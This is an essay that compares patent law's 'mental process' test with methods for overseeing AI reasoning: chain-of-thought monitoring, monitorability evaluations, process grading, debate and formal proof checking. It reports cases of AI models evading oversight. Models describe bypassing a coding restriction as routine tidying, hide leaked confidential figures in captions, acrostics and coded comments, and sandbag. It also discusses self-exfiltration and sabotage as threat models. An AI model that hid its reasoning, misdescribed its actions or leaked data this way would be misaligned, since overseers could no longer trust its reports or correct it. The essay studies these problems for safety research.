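The two training steps describe much the same activity. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each of the network's adjustable numbers would affect its errors, and gradient descent then adjusts the numbers to reduce those errors. Most neural networks learn this way, so the face detector in Example 39 would probably have gone through both. Kim explains that training in general may involve mathematics, but the claim in Example 47 recites mathematics by naming the calculations. Caldwell accepts that the examples don't technically contradict each other, but considers training much more likely to count as abstract after July 2024 than before. The Office doesn't call training mental in either example. Mathematics is a separate category of abstract idea, so a step can count as abstract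 even if no human mind could practically do it.

The network security claim in Example 47 is harder to reconcile with the case law. In *SRI*, the majority doubted that a mind could detect suspicious activity by analyzing packets. The Office cites *SRI* for the steps that find the source address, drop the packets and block the sender, yet it classes the detection as mental. The most likely explanation is that SRI's claim specified network monitors and the kinds of packet data they examine, while the Office's hypothetical claim does not limit how the network finds an anomaly and so covers easy cases that a person could spot.

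This reading makes sense for patents, since an applicant who describes a step vaguely seeks control over every way of doing it. But under it, the less an applicant explains about how the machine works, the more likely an examiner is to decide that a mind could do the same. For an overseer, vagueness should count against a step, because an agent that writes only that it found an anomaly gives her very little to check.

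Dropping packets and blocking a sender belong in another group because they are actions, which a mind alone can't perform. An overseer can still confirm afterwards, from the network's logs, that the system did both. The Office approved the claim because the system stopped attacks in real time, without waiting for a network administrator to react. Speed was therefore a large part of the reason for approval, although courts that apply the broad reading give no credit for it.

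### Clusters and waveforms

In Example 48, software separates the voices of several people whom a microphone recorded talking at once. A neural network turns the recording into vectors, which are lists of numbers, so that sounds from the same speaker get similar vectors. According to the claim as reproduced in Mintz (2024), the software then sorts the vectors into clusters "corresponding to the different sources", synthesizes a speech waveform from each cluster, and stitches the waveforms together without the unwanted speaker.

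The Office, as quoted by Caldwell, classes the sorting as mental because it covers a person "arbitrarily selecting groups of vector and mentally assigning them to clusters". But the claim requires clusters that correspond to the speakers. Grouping the vectors arbitrarily is a different and much easier task, and it would almost never produce those clusters.

The amount of work doesn't separate the two steps either. Suppose the software cuts each second of sound into 100 short frames, divides each frame into 129 bands of pitch, and gives every piece a vector of 20 numbers. One second of conversation then produces 12,900 vectors, or 258,000 numbers. A person working by hand would have to calculate distances between vectors repeatedly to sort them, and add up a great many sine waves to synthesize a waveform. Both tasks are very large amounts of simple arithmetic, so if the amount makes synthesis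 impractical, it should make sorting impractical too.

The Office could reply that sorting, unlike synthesis, has easy cases. Anyone can see two clusters in (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1), (8, 9), (9, 8) and (9, 9). Telephone-quality speech takes 8,000 numbers a second, so even a tenth of a second requires 800, each the sum of many waves. This is a reasonable point about vectors in general, but the vectors in this claim come from recorded speech, and on the assumptions above, a tenth of a second of speech produces 1,290 vectors.

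A better defense starts from what each step produces. Sorting produces a judgment that certain things belong together, such as that two sounds came from the same person, and people make judgments like that all the time. Synthesis produces a signal that can drive a loudspeaker, which nobody can make just by thinking. The steps do differ, but the difference is between judging and making, while the Office explains it as a matter of what is practical.

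The classification is nearly the reverse of what an overseer can check. She could never have produced the new recording herself, but she can play it and hear whether the unwanted voice is gone. She could do almost nothing to check the 12,900 vectors and their cluster labels.

The Office's examples may not support strong conclusions. A critic in IPWatchdog's *IPWENSDAYs* (2025) objects that examiners are supposed to read a claim in light of the entire application, but the Office's invented claims come with backgrounds that are "clearly not complete disclosures". A real application would describe how the sorting works, which might make it harder for an examiner to imagine a person doing it.

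### Only what happens in a head

Borella thinks the practical test can't be fixed. The Office classes comparing the sequences of the breast cancer genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 as mental, though this involves tens of thousands of DNA base pairs, but it classes inspecting even a few hundred network packets as beyond the mind. He calls the logic behind such distinctions "paper-thin". A defender could answer that a geneticist can lay two printed sequences side by side and take as long as she likes, whereas packets arrive and disappear. That explains why the Office might treat the two differently, but it also means the test depends as much on the circumstances of the task as on what a mind can do.

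Borella would exclude from patenting only inventions that people are truly meant to perform mentally, so a claim that requires a computer would never count as a mental process. He argues that running software is a physical process that changes electrical states in silicon, and that courts that ignore this confuse instructions with carrying them out. His example is training a large language model, which no one can do in their head.

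Europe already has a version of this rule. Article 52 of the European Patent Convention, which the law firm Browne Jacobson reproduces in its commentary *Supreme Court aligns patentability test with EPO in Emotional Perception case*, excludes "methods for performing mental acts" from what counts as an invention, but only "as such". At the European Patent Office, an applicant whose claim covers performing every step mentally can normally avoid the exclusion by making the claim require a computer.

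In 2011, the English High Court considered the exclusion in an appeal by Halliburton, a party to the 1944 case about echoes in an oil well. Halliburton wanted to patent a way of designing drill bits by simulating on a computer how they cut rock. An earlier English judgment, in Halliburton's 2005 case against Smith International, had suggested that a pure design method might be a mental act. Judge Birss took the narrower view and allowed the appeal. He held that the exclusion covers only acts that a person carries out mentally, so a calculation done on a computer falls outside it even if a person could in theory do the same calculation in her head.

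The UK Supreme Court has since moved the law on computer programs in the same direction. Emotional Perception AI had applied to patent a system in which a neural network recommends music or other media likely to produce a similar emotional response to something the user already likes. The UK Intellectual Property Office refused, because the same article excludes computer programs "as such". According to the court's *Press Summary of Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), the justices unanimously allowed the company's appeal on February 11, 2026. They held that a neural network is a computer program, whatever hardware it runs on. But they abandoned the test that English courts had used since 2006 and adopted the European one, under which a claim is not excluded as a computer program if it involves any physical hardware, however ordinary. The claim passed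 because a neural network can run only on hardware.

The justices called the hardware test a "very low hurdle" and sent the case back to the UK office, so the company doesn't have its patent yet. An official must now set aside any features that don't contribute to the invention's technical character and decide whether what remains is new and inventive. The ruling did not concern mental acts. But Article 52 lists the exclusions for mental acts and computer programs in the same paragraph, and it would be odd if including a computer took a claim outside one exclusion but not the other.

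This arrangement addresses the worry about clever drafting, which is the best argument for the broad reading. An applicant can escape the exclusion by adding a computer, but the computer won't make an old or obvious idea inventive. American law also requires a patented invention to be new and not obvious, so other rules may be able to do what the broad reading does.

The narrowest reading is the clearest, but it is the least useful for sorting an AI system's reasoning. Nothing a language model does happens in a human head, so under Borella's test every step in the welfare agent's work would be non-mental, from the 60,000 comparisons to the note that one woman's record shows no benefit.

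### Courts, examiners and Congress

An inventor who satisfies the Office's test may still lose the patent in court. The Office stressed that its 2024 guidance does not change the law, according to A&O Shearman's *USPTO Updates Guidance On Patent Subject Matter Eligibility For AI* (2024). Congress has never given the Office a general power to decide what is patentable, so its guidance tells examiners how the Office understands the case law. The Federal Circuit held in *In re Rudy* (2020) that its own decisions control where the guidance differs from them. For example, in *Oasis Tooling*, Lourie called it "immaterial" that people can't process chip designs as the computer does, but an examiner following Kim's memo would have to take that fact seriously.

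Congress could settle the matter by passing the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, which Senators Thom Tillis and Chris Coons reintroduced in May 2025. The bill would replace the exceptions that judges have read into Section 101 with a short list in the statute. The list includes mental processes, but only those that a person performs solely in the mind, which is close to Borella's position. For business and other economic methods, the bill's test is more like the practical reading. It allows a patent if nobody could practically perform the method without a machine. *The Supreme Court Broke Patent Eligibility* (Osenga, 2026) reported that the Senate Judiciary Committee was to examine the bill in the week of July 12, 2026. Congress had not passed it by then. If the bill passes, a court could no longer reject a claim like Oasis Tooling's, which requires a processor and a memory, on the ground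 that a human mind can compare two designs.

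## The monitoring view: a step can be overseen if the model has to write it down

Chain-of-thought monitoring starts from a limit on the model, whereas both readings of the patent exclusion start from what a person can do. Supporters of monitoring argue that a language model can't solve a long enough problem without writing down part of its reasoning, so whoever reads the chain of thought has a chance to catch a harmful plan before the model carries it out. Korbak and colleagues made this case in 2025, and much of the later research tests some part of it.

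### Necessity and habit

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain of thought may reveal what a model is doing. The first, necessity, is that the model can't do some tasks without writing its reasoning down. The second, propensity, is that it tends to write its reasoning down even on tasks it could do without writing.

The welfare agent's note that a woman's federal record shows no benefit is probably a case of propensity, since the agent could have looked at the record and gone straight to the next step. Such notes help the official, but nothing guarantees that the agent will write them. A developer who rewards short reasoning may teach the agent to leave them out, and a model that learns someone is reading may leave out the ones that matter most. Korbak and colleagues therefore think monitoring can catch some misbehavior in these cases, but a chain of thought with no sign of it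 is only weak evidence of good behavior.

Necessity is a stronger basis for monitoring, because it comes from the way the model is built. But it helps with safety only if serious harm requires hard reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think the worst things a model might do, such as copying itself to an outside computer or sabotaging research without getting caught, would probably require planning ahead, though they leave the question open. Some harmful actions take almost no thought, especially once people trust AI systems with important decisions. If the welfare office let its agent cancel benefits, the agent could do a lot of damage with one careless command.

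A reader also has to understand what the model writes. In principle a model could use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because they first learned language by predicting human writing and still use words much as people do. They warn that models could lose this habit after a great deal of further training that rewards only correct answers.

### Five cups and forty swaps

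Nearly all leading language models are transformers, in which information moves in one direction through a stack of layers. Each layer can use what the layers below it have computed, for both the current token and earlier ones, but it can't use results from the layers above it. To get a result from the top layer to the bottom layer, the model has to write it down as a token, which the next forward pass can take in at the bottom. Without writing, the model can't carry out a chain of dependent operations longer than its stack of layers allows.

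Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and somebody swaps two of them, then two more, forty times in all. The model has to say which cup ends up in the fourth position. If it keeps notes, they might begin like this:

| Swap | Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 | 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | E C A D B |
| 4 | 3 and 4 | E C D A B |

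The model needs only the line above and the next swap to write each line. The fortieth line contains the answer. A person can check any line in a few seconds, and if the model makes a mistake, she can see where.

Without notes, the model has to name the cup in the next token, so it has to work through all forty swaps in a single pass. It could do this in fewer than forty dependent steps, because it can combine two swaps into one rearrangement without knowing where the cups are. For example, swaps 1 and 2 together move whichever cups are in positions 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2 into positions 1 to 5, in that order. A model could combine all twenty pairs of swaps at the same time, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Six rounds would reduce the forty swaps to 20, 10, 5, 3, 2 and finally 1 rearrangement. A model with dozens of layers might have room for six rounds if its training had taught it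 the method. But more swaps need more rounds, and the number of layers is fixed.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies a general version of this puzzle, with arbitrary rearrangements of five items in place of swaps. It proves, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the puzzle at every length with a chain of thought but not without one. In the paper's experiments, small transformers trained on the puzzle solved it with written steps, but without them were right about 20% of the time in most cases, which is what guessing among five items would achieve.

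The models that wrote notes had also seen the intermediate results during training, and this extra information might have been why they did better. To check, Li and colleagues gave other models the intermediate results as extra training labels but didn't let them write out steps. Those models still did badly, which suggests that writing the steps made the difference.

The amount of writing matters too. In the proof by Li and colleagues, the model performs one simple operation per written token, and each token resets the depth of the calculation to zero. A calculation with a thousand simple operations therefore takes about a thousand tokens. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that the model gains little if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length, but gains real power on problems that have to be solved in sequence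 if the number grows in proportion to the length.

For a problem 1,000 tokens long, the logarithm is about ten. Li and colleagues explain that so few steps add little because the model could consider every possible set of notes in parallel. Ten yes-or-no notes have only 1,024 possible combinations. So, at least in theory, the model could do without a very short chain of thought. Padding didn't help either in an earlier experiment they cite, where a model that wrote only a row of dots before answering did no better than one that answered immediately.

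These theorems describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so a developer can't use them to determine whether a particular model can follow forty or four hundred swaps in one pass.

### How much fits in one pass

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind propose a more concrete measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a model's calculation into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations, each needing the result of the one before, between one readable point and the next. In an ordinary transformer, the readable points are the tokens.

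Brown-Cohen and colleagues report upper limits on the chain's length, because the same calculation might be arranged in a shorter chain and nobody has a practical way to find the shortest. For the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 27 billion parameters, the limit is 11,662 operations with the longest text the model accepts. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations.

One person doing all the arithmetic at one operation a second would need well over a thousand years to produce a single token. Enough people working in parallel at that speed, and passing results along instantly, could finish in a little over three hours, because no chain of dependent operations is longer than 11,662.

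This limit holds only while the model has to pass its results through readable text. In a design called continuous latent chain of thought, the model feeds its internal numbers straight back into the first layer instead of writing a token. If nobody can read those numbers, the depth is multiplied by the number of hidden thoughts, so a thousand of them would raise the limit for the 27-billion-parameter model to nearly 12 million. A model with a lasting memory made of unreadable numbers would have no fixed limit, because it could keep building on old results from one conversation to the next.

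Looped models send the text through the same layers several times before producing a token, so varying the number of loops partly tests whether greater depth makes monitoring harder. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) does this with the Ouro family of models, which use four loops by default. With eight loops, a monitor reading the chain of thought did worse on three of eight tasks, which involved logic, science and engineering. Results on the other five stayed fairly stable.

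Anyone measuring depth must also decide what counts as readable. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) count tokens as readable if the model first learned them from material people can understand, and if the developer hasn't since added new symbols or turned the old ones into a code for something else. A developer can apply this rule before training begins, which helps when choosing a design. The rule is lenient, however, because tokens still count as readable even if later training turns the chain of thought into gibberish.

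Sheffield and colleagues find that depth has grown slowly among models whose weights are public. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do far more than earlier models without a chain of thought, so models are evidently learning to do more within the limit that depth sets.

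### Pen and paper

A model uses its chain of thought much as a person uses pen and paper. Patent judges ask what a person can do in her head, even if she takes notes. Korbak and colleagues treat the chain of thought as the model's notes when they ask what it can do in its layers. Writing a step down makes no difference in patent law, but it is crucial to an overseer, because she can read what the model wrote but can't read its layers.

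People and models also have different limits. A person given too much work runs out of time and attention. A model can do an enormous amount of work at once in a forward pass, but only a limited number of steps in sequence.

The official would need months to make the welfare agent's 60,000 comparisons, but no comparison depends on another, so the job is large without being deep. The necessity argument therefore gives her no reason to expect the agent to write them out. It also doesn't guarantee that the agent will write out how it assesses the father's work history. The agent has to identify him, find his record, add up the qualifying work and apply the rule. These steps depend on one another, but a capable model might do all four in one pass.

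The argument applies best to long sequences. Suppose one man's work record contains forty conflicting entries, and each correction changes how the agent should read the next entry. As in the cup problem, the agent would probably need to write notes, and the official could check them one at a time.

### What the notes have to contain

A chain of thought helps an overseer only if she can follow it and it leaves out nothing important. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores these qualities separately, from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether a person can read and follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the chain of thought contains all the reasoning a person would need to arrive at the model's output.

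Their scoring instructions include several answers to a question about a right triangle with short sides of 3 and 4. In each of these the model correctly gives the length of the long side as 5:

| What the model wrote first | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Named the Pythagorean theorem and worked through 9 + 16 = 25 | 4 | 4 |
| Gave the full argument in German, though the question was in English | 0 | 4 |
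| Did all the arithmetic without naming the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Stated only that the square root of 25 is 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Gave the correct argument, rejected it for an invented "law of triangles", and got 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

The last row is odd because anyone reading that chain of thought would wonder why the model answered 5. Emmons and colleagues give it the top score because the reasoning that leads to 5 is written out where a monitor could find it. They leave it to a separate test to check whether the reasoning agrees with the answer.

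The test for coverage is similar to the patent test. A patent examiner decides whether a hypothetical person could perform the step, and someone scoring coverage decides whether a hypothetical person with the user's expertise could get from the written reasoning to the output. The examiner lets this person use any method that fits the words of the claim, while Emmons and colleagues let the person add only trivial steps. If the welfare agent wrote only that it had found 212 probable matches, it would score badly on coverage.

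What counts as trivial depends on the reader. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that also knows this can still follow the work. But if a benefits lawyer left out a step that seemed too obvious to write down, a newly hired official might not be able to follow the reasoning. In practice another language model does the scoring, and Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that its abilities affect which steps it lets the first model skip.

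Coverage also resembles the in-principle reading, because length doesn't lower the score. An agent that wrote out all 60,000 comparisons could get a perfect coverage score, although the official would never finish reading them.

Emmons and colleagues first checked their scoring model by damaging good chains of thought. Deleting important steps lowered the coverage scores, and putting the text into code lowered the legibility scores. They then scored five reasoning models from 2025 on hard questions. All five averaged at least 97% of the maximum for legibility and 95% for coverage. Qwen3 235B scored lowest, and it sometimes seemed to guess at a crucial step and hide the guess.

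These numbers are encouraging, but they are a language model's estimate of what people could follow, and experiments with human readers may turn out differently. Emmons and colleagues also scored only correct answers, because a model that can't solve a problem tends to write confusing notes. The official has to find the wrong answers, so she can't leave them out.

### Testing whether a monitor can tell

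Researchers can also test monitors. In December 2025 OpenAI published 13 evaluations, run in 24 environments, in which a model does a task and a monitor answers a question about what the model did. The researchers already know the answer. The result depends on the monitor as well as the model, because a better monitor can learn more from the same text.

The evaluations come in three types. In an intervention test, the researchers change something, such as by adding a hint to a question, and the monitor must detect whether the hint influenced the answer. A process test uses a problem with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems, and the monitor must identify the steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor must predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

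OpenAI summarizes the results with a metric called g-mean² (the square of the geometric mean), which is the product of two rates. The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears none of the honest work, so it scores zero.

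Intervention tests need an adjustment because a model may choose the hinted answer even without the hint. Suppose it gives that answer in 6 of 30 attempts without the hint and in 21 of 30 with it. The hint raised the rate from 0.2 to 0.7, an effect of 0.5. About 6 of the 21 answers would have been the same anyway, so the hint accounts for only about 15 of them, or 71%. A good monitor shouldn't find the hint's influence in all 21, and the metric allows for this.

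With only thirty attempts each way, a useless hint will often seem to work by chance, and the monitor then loses points for missing an influence that never existed. Guan and colleagues now split the attempts at random, using 18 from each group to decide whether the effect is large enough to count and the other 12 to calculate the score. This correction removed an apparent drop in monitorability late in training in one evaluation of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the monitor had little left to detect.

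OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly easy to monitor. In almost every setting, monitors did better when they read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and final outputs. Longer chains of thought generally made monitoring easier. Monitoring was weaker in some areas, and scores were very low on a test of whether a monitor can detect reasoning about pleasing the user.

Follow-up questions also helped the monitor. The researchers asked the models, for example, "Did you use the hint in a meaningful way to choose your ..." and gave the monitor the new chain of thought. The monitor improved less when it saw only the new answer, so the reasoning contained more useful information than the replies. The welfare official could ask her agent whether it had compared every pair of records, and she should read its reasoning about the question as well as its reply.

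### When the notes aren't enough

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even when a model has to write down some of its reasoning, it may leave out the part an overseer needs. The welfare agent, for example, might write pages reconciling a man's work record without mentioning why it investigated his case and not his neighbor's.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families and found that monitoring failed in some cases where the model needed its chain of thought to get the answer. Earlier failures had come from tasks the model could have done without a chain of thought, so a defender of monitoring could say that the text only rationalized an answer the model had already reached. The new experiments rule out that explanation. The paper also treats necessity as a matter of degree and finds failures at three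 levels.

The results for Astra raise a different worry, that models will need to write less. In 2026, OpenAI ran its evaluations on Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the monitor. Reading the chain of thought still worked much better than looking only at actions. But at most lengths, the monitor learned less from Astra's chains of thought than from Sol's. Astra's were also shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. Astra sometimes used milder words, too. When it got around a restriction in a coding task, it tended to describe the workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol more openly wrote that it was bypassing the restriction.

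Astra scored higher than Sol when the monitor saw only actions, in one case because it was worse at hiding things. Both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Sol hid them in places like captions and acrostics, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments on a web page. So a higher score doesn't always mean that a model is more open.

OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter, less informative chains of thought. It thinks Astra has less need to write down its reasoning and also less tendency to do so. Developers may be able to restore that tendency. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training models specifically for monitorability improved it, even in models where it had already declined.

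A model's need to write down its steps is harder to restore, but a developer can choose a model that needs to write down more of them. In its 2025 experiments, OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. The smaller model uses more computing power, and OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax". The company trained only one model of each size, so the exact amount is uncertain.

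## The verification view: a step can be overseen if checking it is easier than doing it

Even if a model writes down every step of its work, an overseer may not be able to tell whether a step is right. On the verification view, oversight depends on how hard a step is to check, so patent law's test of whether a person could do the step is the wrong one. Researchers call the difference in difficulty between solving a problem and checking a solution the "asymmetry of verification". *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) uses it to sort the benchmarks on which developers compare language models.

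### Doing a step and checking it

Doing and checking combine in four ways:

| | A person can check it | A person can't check it |
|---|---|---|
| A person can do it | Adding up a month's invoices | Forming a hunch that someone is honest |
| A person can't do it | Finding a schedule that meets many constraints | Establishing that no better schedule exists, when the model offers no proof |

The welfare official can check a total by adding the invoices again. If she interviews an applicant and comes away convinced that he is honest, she can't check that hunch by going over it again. She may learn later that he lied, but by then she will have made her decision.

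Now suppose her agent has to fit sixty one-hour hearings into one week so that no caseworker, interpreter or room has two at once. She might never find such a timetable herself, but she can check one by looking for overlaps in each person's list and each room's list. If the agent adds that no timetable could finish sooner and gives no reason, she can't check that claim, because she can't search all the alternatives. A reason would help. For example, if thirty of the hearings need the same interpreter, every timetable must last at least thirty hours, so one that lasts exactly thirty is as short as possible.

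Computer scientists call evidence of this kind a certificate. Suppose a model reports that 8051 is not a prime number. A person looking for a factor by dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on would fail 22 times before she reached 83. If the model writes 8051 = 83 × 97, she can check the claim with one multiplication. She multiplies 83 by 100 to get 8300, then subtracts 83 × 3, or 249, to get 8051. She doesn't need to know whether the model tried every prime, used the fact that 8051 is 90² − 7², or produced the factors by chance.

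A certificate covers only the claim it comes with. Multiplying 83 by 97 shows that 8051 has factors, but not that 83 and 97 are prime, which would take a few more divisions to check. 8053 is prime, so a model has no factors of it to show. To confirm that it is prime, the official could divide it by all 24 primes up to 89. Short certificates for primes also exist, but a reader needs a fair amount of number theory to use one, so whether a step is checkable depends partly on who is checking.

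The patent categories fit this table badly. The USPTO's 2019 guidance gives observations, evaluations, judgments and opinions as its standard examples of mental processes. An overseer can often confirm an observation by looking again, but often nobody can check a judgment or opinion, even though anyone can form one. For example, the animators in *McRO* worked by eye, and none of them could have proved another's choice wrong.

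Some judgments are easier to check than others. When the welfare agent concludes that a father's work history satisfies the legal rule, the official can compare the history with the rule. But if the agent writes that an applicant's account "seems credible", she has nothing to compare it with. An overseer who treated mental steps as safe would accept this judgment without checking it, because it looks like one that officials make every day.

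### Grading one step at a time

Researchers have trained models using the fact that checking a step can be easier than doing it. A person who can't solve a problem may still notice a bad step in a solution, so developers can pay people to grade steps and use the grades to reward the model.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison between grading final answers and grading the steps that lead to them. An answer can be right even when a step is wrong. For example, a student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. Uesato and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers was enough to get correct answers, and took less human labeling. Grading the steps, or approximating such grading, helped to get sound reasoning as well. They generally recommended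 grading outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and grading steps otherwise.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) did this on a much larger scale. Labelers produced 1,085,590 labels for individual steps in mathematical solutions. After dropping quality-control labels and steps that a labeler couldn't finish grading, the team kept about 800,000, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They used the labels to train a process reward model, which grades steps itself. Most labels came from wrong solutions. In the main phase, the team had the current grading model rank several attempts at each problem, then showed labelers the wrong ones it ranked highest, because labels on obvious mistakes would have improved the model little.

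This method assumes that a person can tell whether a step is right by looking at it. Mathematics suits that assumption unusually well, but Lightman and colleagues had to screen out labelers who agreed with reference labels less than 75% of the time.

Human labels are expensive, so later researchers looked for substitutes. One method is to run the model many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. This measures whether the step is promising, which is not quite the same as being valid. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead gets its labels from the proof checker Lean and uses them to train a model that grades proofs written in ordinary language.

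Outside mathematics, it is less clear what a correct step is. *PRO-Step* (2026) trained a grader for systems that look up documents before answering. A model supplied the labels, and the researchers compared them with a frontier model's judgments. They measured agreement by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. Reasoning steps were judged on whether they provided "new useful information", and the researchers attributed the low agreement to the subjectivity of that question. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, so the exact figure may be unreliable, but the low agreement matters because a chain of thought consists largely of such steps.

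Agents' actions raise a similar problem. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so researchers have to estimate this from what happens later. It proposes simple automatic checks on each operation, based on the types of input and output the operation declares. If the welfare agent calls a tool that should return a date of birth, a program can confirm that the tool returned a date, but this check doesn't show whether the date belongs to the right man.

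### Letting two models argue

The official can test the claim that no better schedule exists, even though it looks uncheckable, because a better schedule would refute it. She could ask a second AI system to find one, then check whatever it offers. If the second system finds nothing, she has some evidence for the claim, but how much depends on the system's skill and how hard it searched.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving et al., 2018) turned this idea into a general method. Two AI systems argue for different answers before a human judge, and each is rewarded for winning. Irving and colleagues hoped that the judge could settle disputes about problems she could not solve herself.

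Counting prime numbers shows how this might work. Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, says there are 26 primes between 1 and 100. There are 25. Alice must split the range in two and give a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to 26. At least one of them is then wrong. Bob, her opponent, picks a wrong one, and Alice has to split that range in turn:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it |
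|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 89–94, 2 in 95–100 |
| 95–100 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 95–97, 1 in 98–100 |
| 98–100 | 1 | 0 | 1 in 98–99, 0 at 100 |
| 98–99 | 1 | 0 | 0 at 98, 1 at 99 |

Alice ends up claiming that 99 is prime. The judge, who never counted anything, only has to add pairs of small numbers and notice that 99 is 9 × 11. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about all the numbers up to a hundred digits long would take about 330 rounds.

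Irving and colleagues describe the advantage in terms of complexity theory. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and is thought to be far larger. They prove that a debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, even if the judge can do only quick calculations. They present this as an analogy and don't expect real systems to do so well.

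The judge may not need to read much. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many times a judge has to consult the transcript. It proves that for any problem debate can settle in this theoretical sense, the number need only grow with the logarithm of the problem's size, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is about twenty.

These results depend on Bob knowing which of Alice's counts is wrong. Suppose he could tell that 26 was too many but couldn't count the primes in either half. A dishonest Alice could keep splitting the question into parts that neither of them can evaluate, and Bob would have to guess where the error was. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

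*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the rules to deal with this problem. Alice still breaks the argument into smaller claims, but Bob only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice, rather than Bob, then has to say which estimate is wrong and in which direction. The paper proves that an honest Bob can win against a false argument. To prove that a true argument can succeed, it needs an extra assumption called stability, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates don't overturn the conclusion. A true but fragile argument might therefore lose, which is safer than a false argument winning.

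All versions of debate assume that the judge can settle the last small claim correctly, won't favor a debater for speaking better, and has some minimum ability, below which a debate confuses her. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews the experiments, which gave mixed results. In one early study, debates did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Later researchers found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 took their place. Training models to debate against themselves improved a judge's accuracy by about 4%.

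The review also reports that debate did little better than asking a weak model judge directly, unless the debaters had information the judge lacked. Hiding information from the judge is convenient for an experiment, but it tests whether debate can make up for missing information. An overseer of advanced AI may have all the information and still not understand it. GPT-4 is also long out of date. Current models might argue better, but that could help the dishonest side too.

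### What a proof checker leaves for people to check

In mathematics, a program can do nearly all of the checking. A mathematician or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code in a language such as Lean. Lean's kernel, a small program, then checks that every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust or even understand whoever wrote the proof.

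In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, but checking his work was slow, and two months into the review of his first version, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him a year to close. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude took 11 days to write its proof, which runs to 13 million lines. Anthropic reports in a separate write-up that the only Lean people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

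That line is the most important part for a person to read. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reproduces it. In words, if n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Anyone who remembers school algebra can see that this is the theorem Fermat meant.

Other statements are harder to read. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that solves the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space around, and an invariant subspace is a flat slice through the origin that the operator never moves anything out of. When a globe spins, for example, points on its axis stay on the axis. The origin and the whole space are always invariant. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, but more than one, every linear operator has another invariant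 subspace besides these two. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether the same was true in Hilbert spaces with infinitely many dimensions, which still have lengths and angles. Claude proved that it isn't by constructing an operator whose only closed invariant subspaces are the origin and the whole space.

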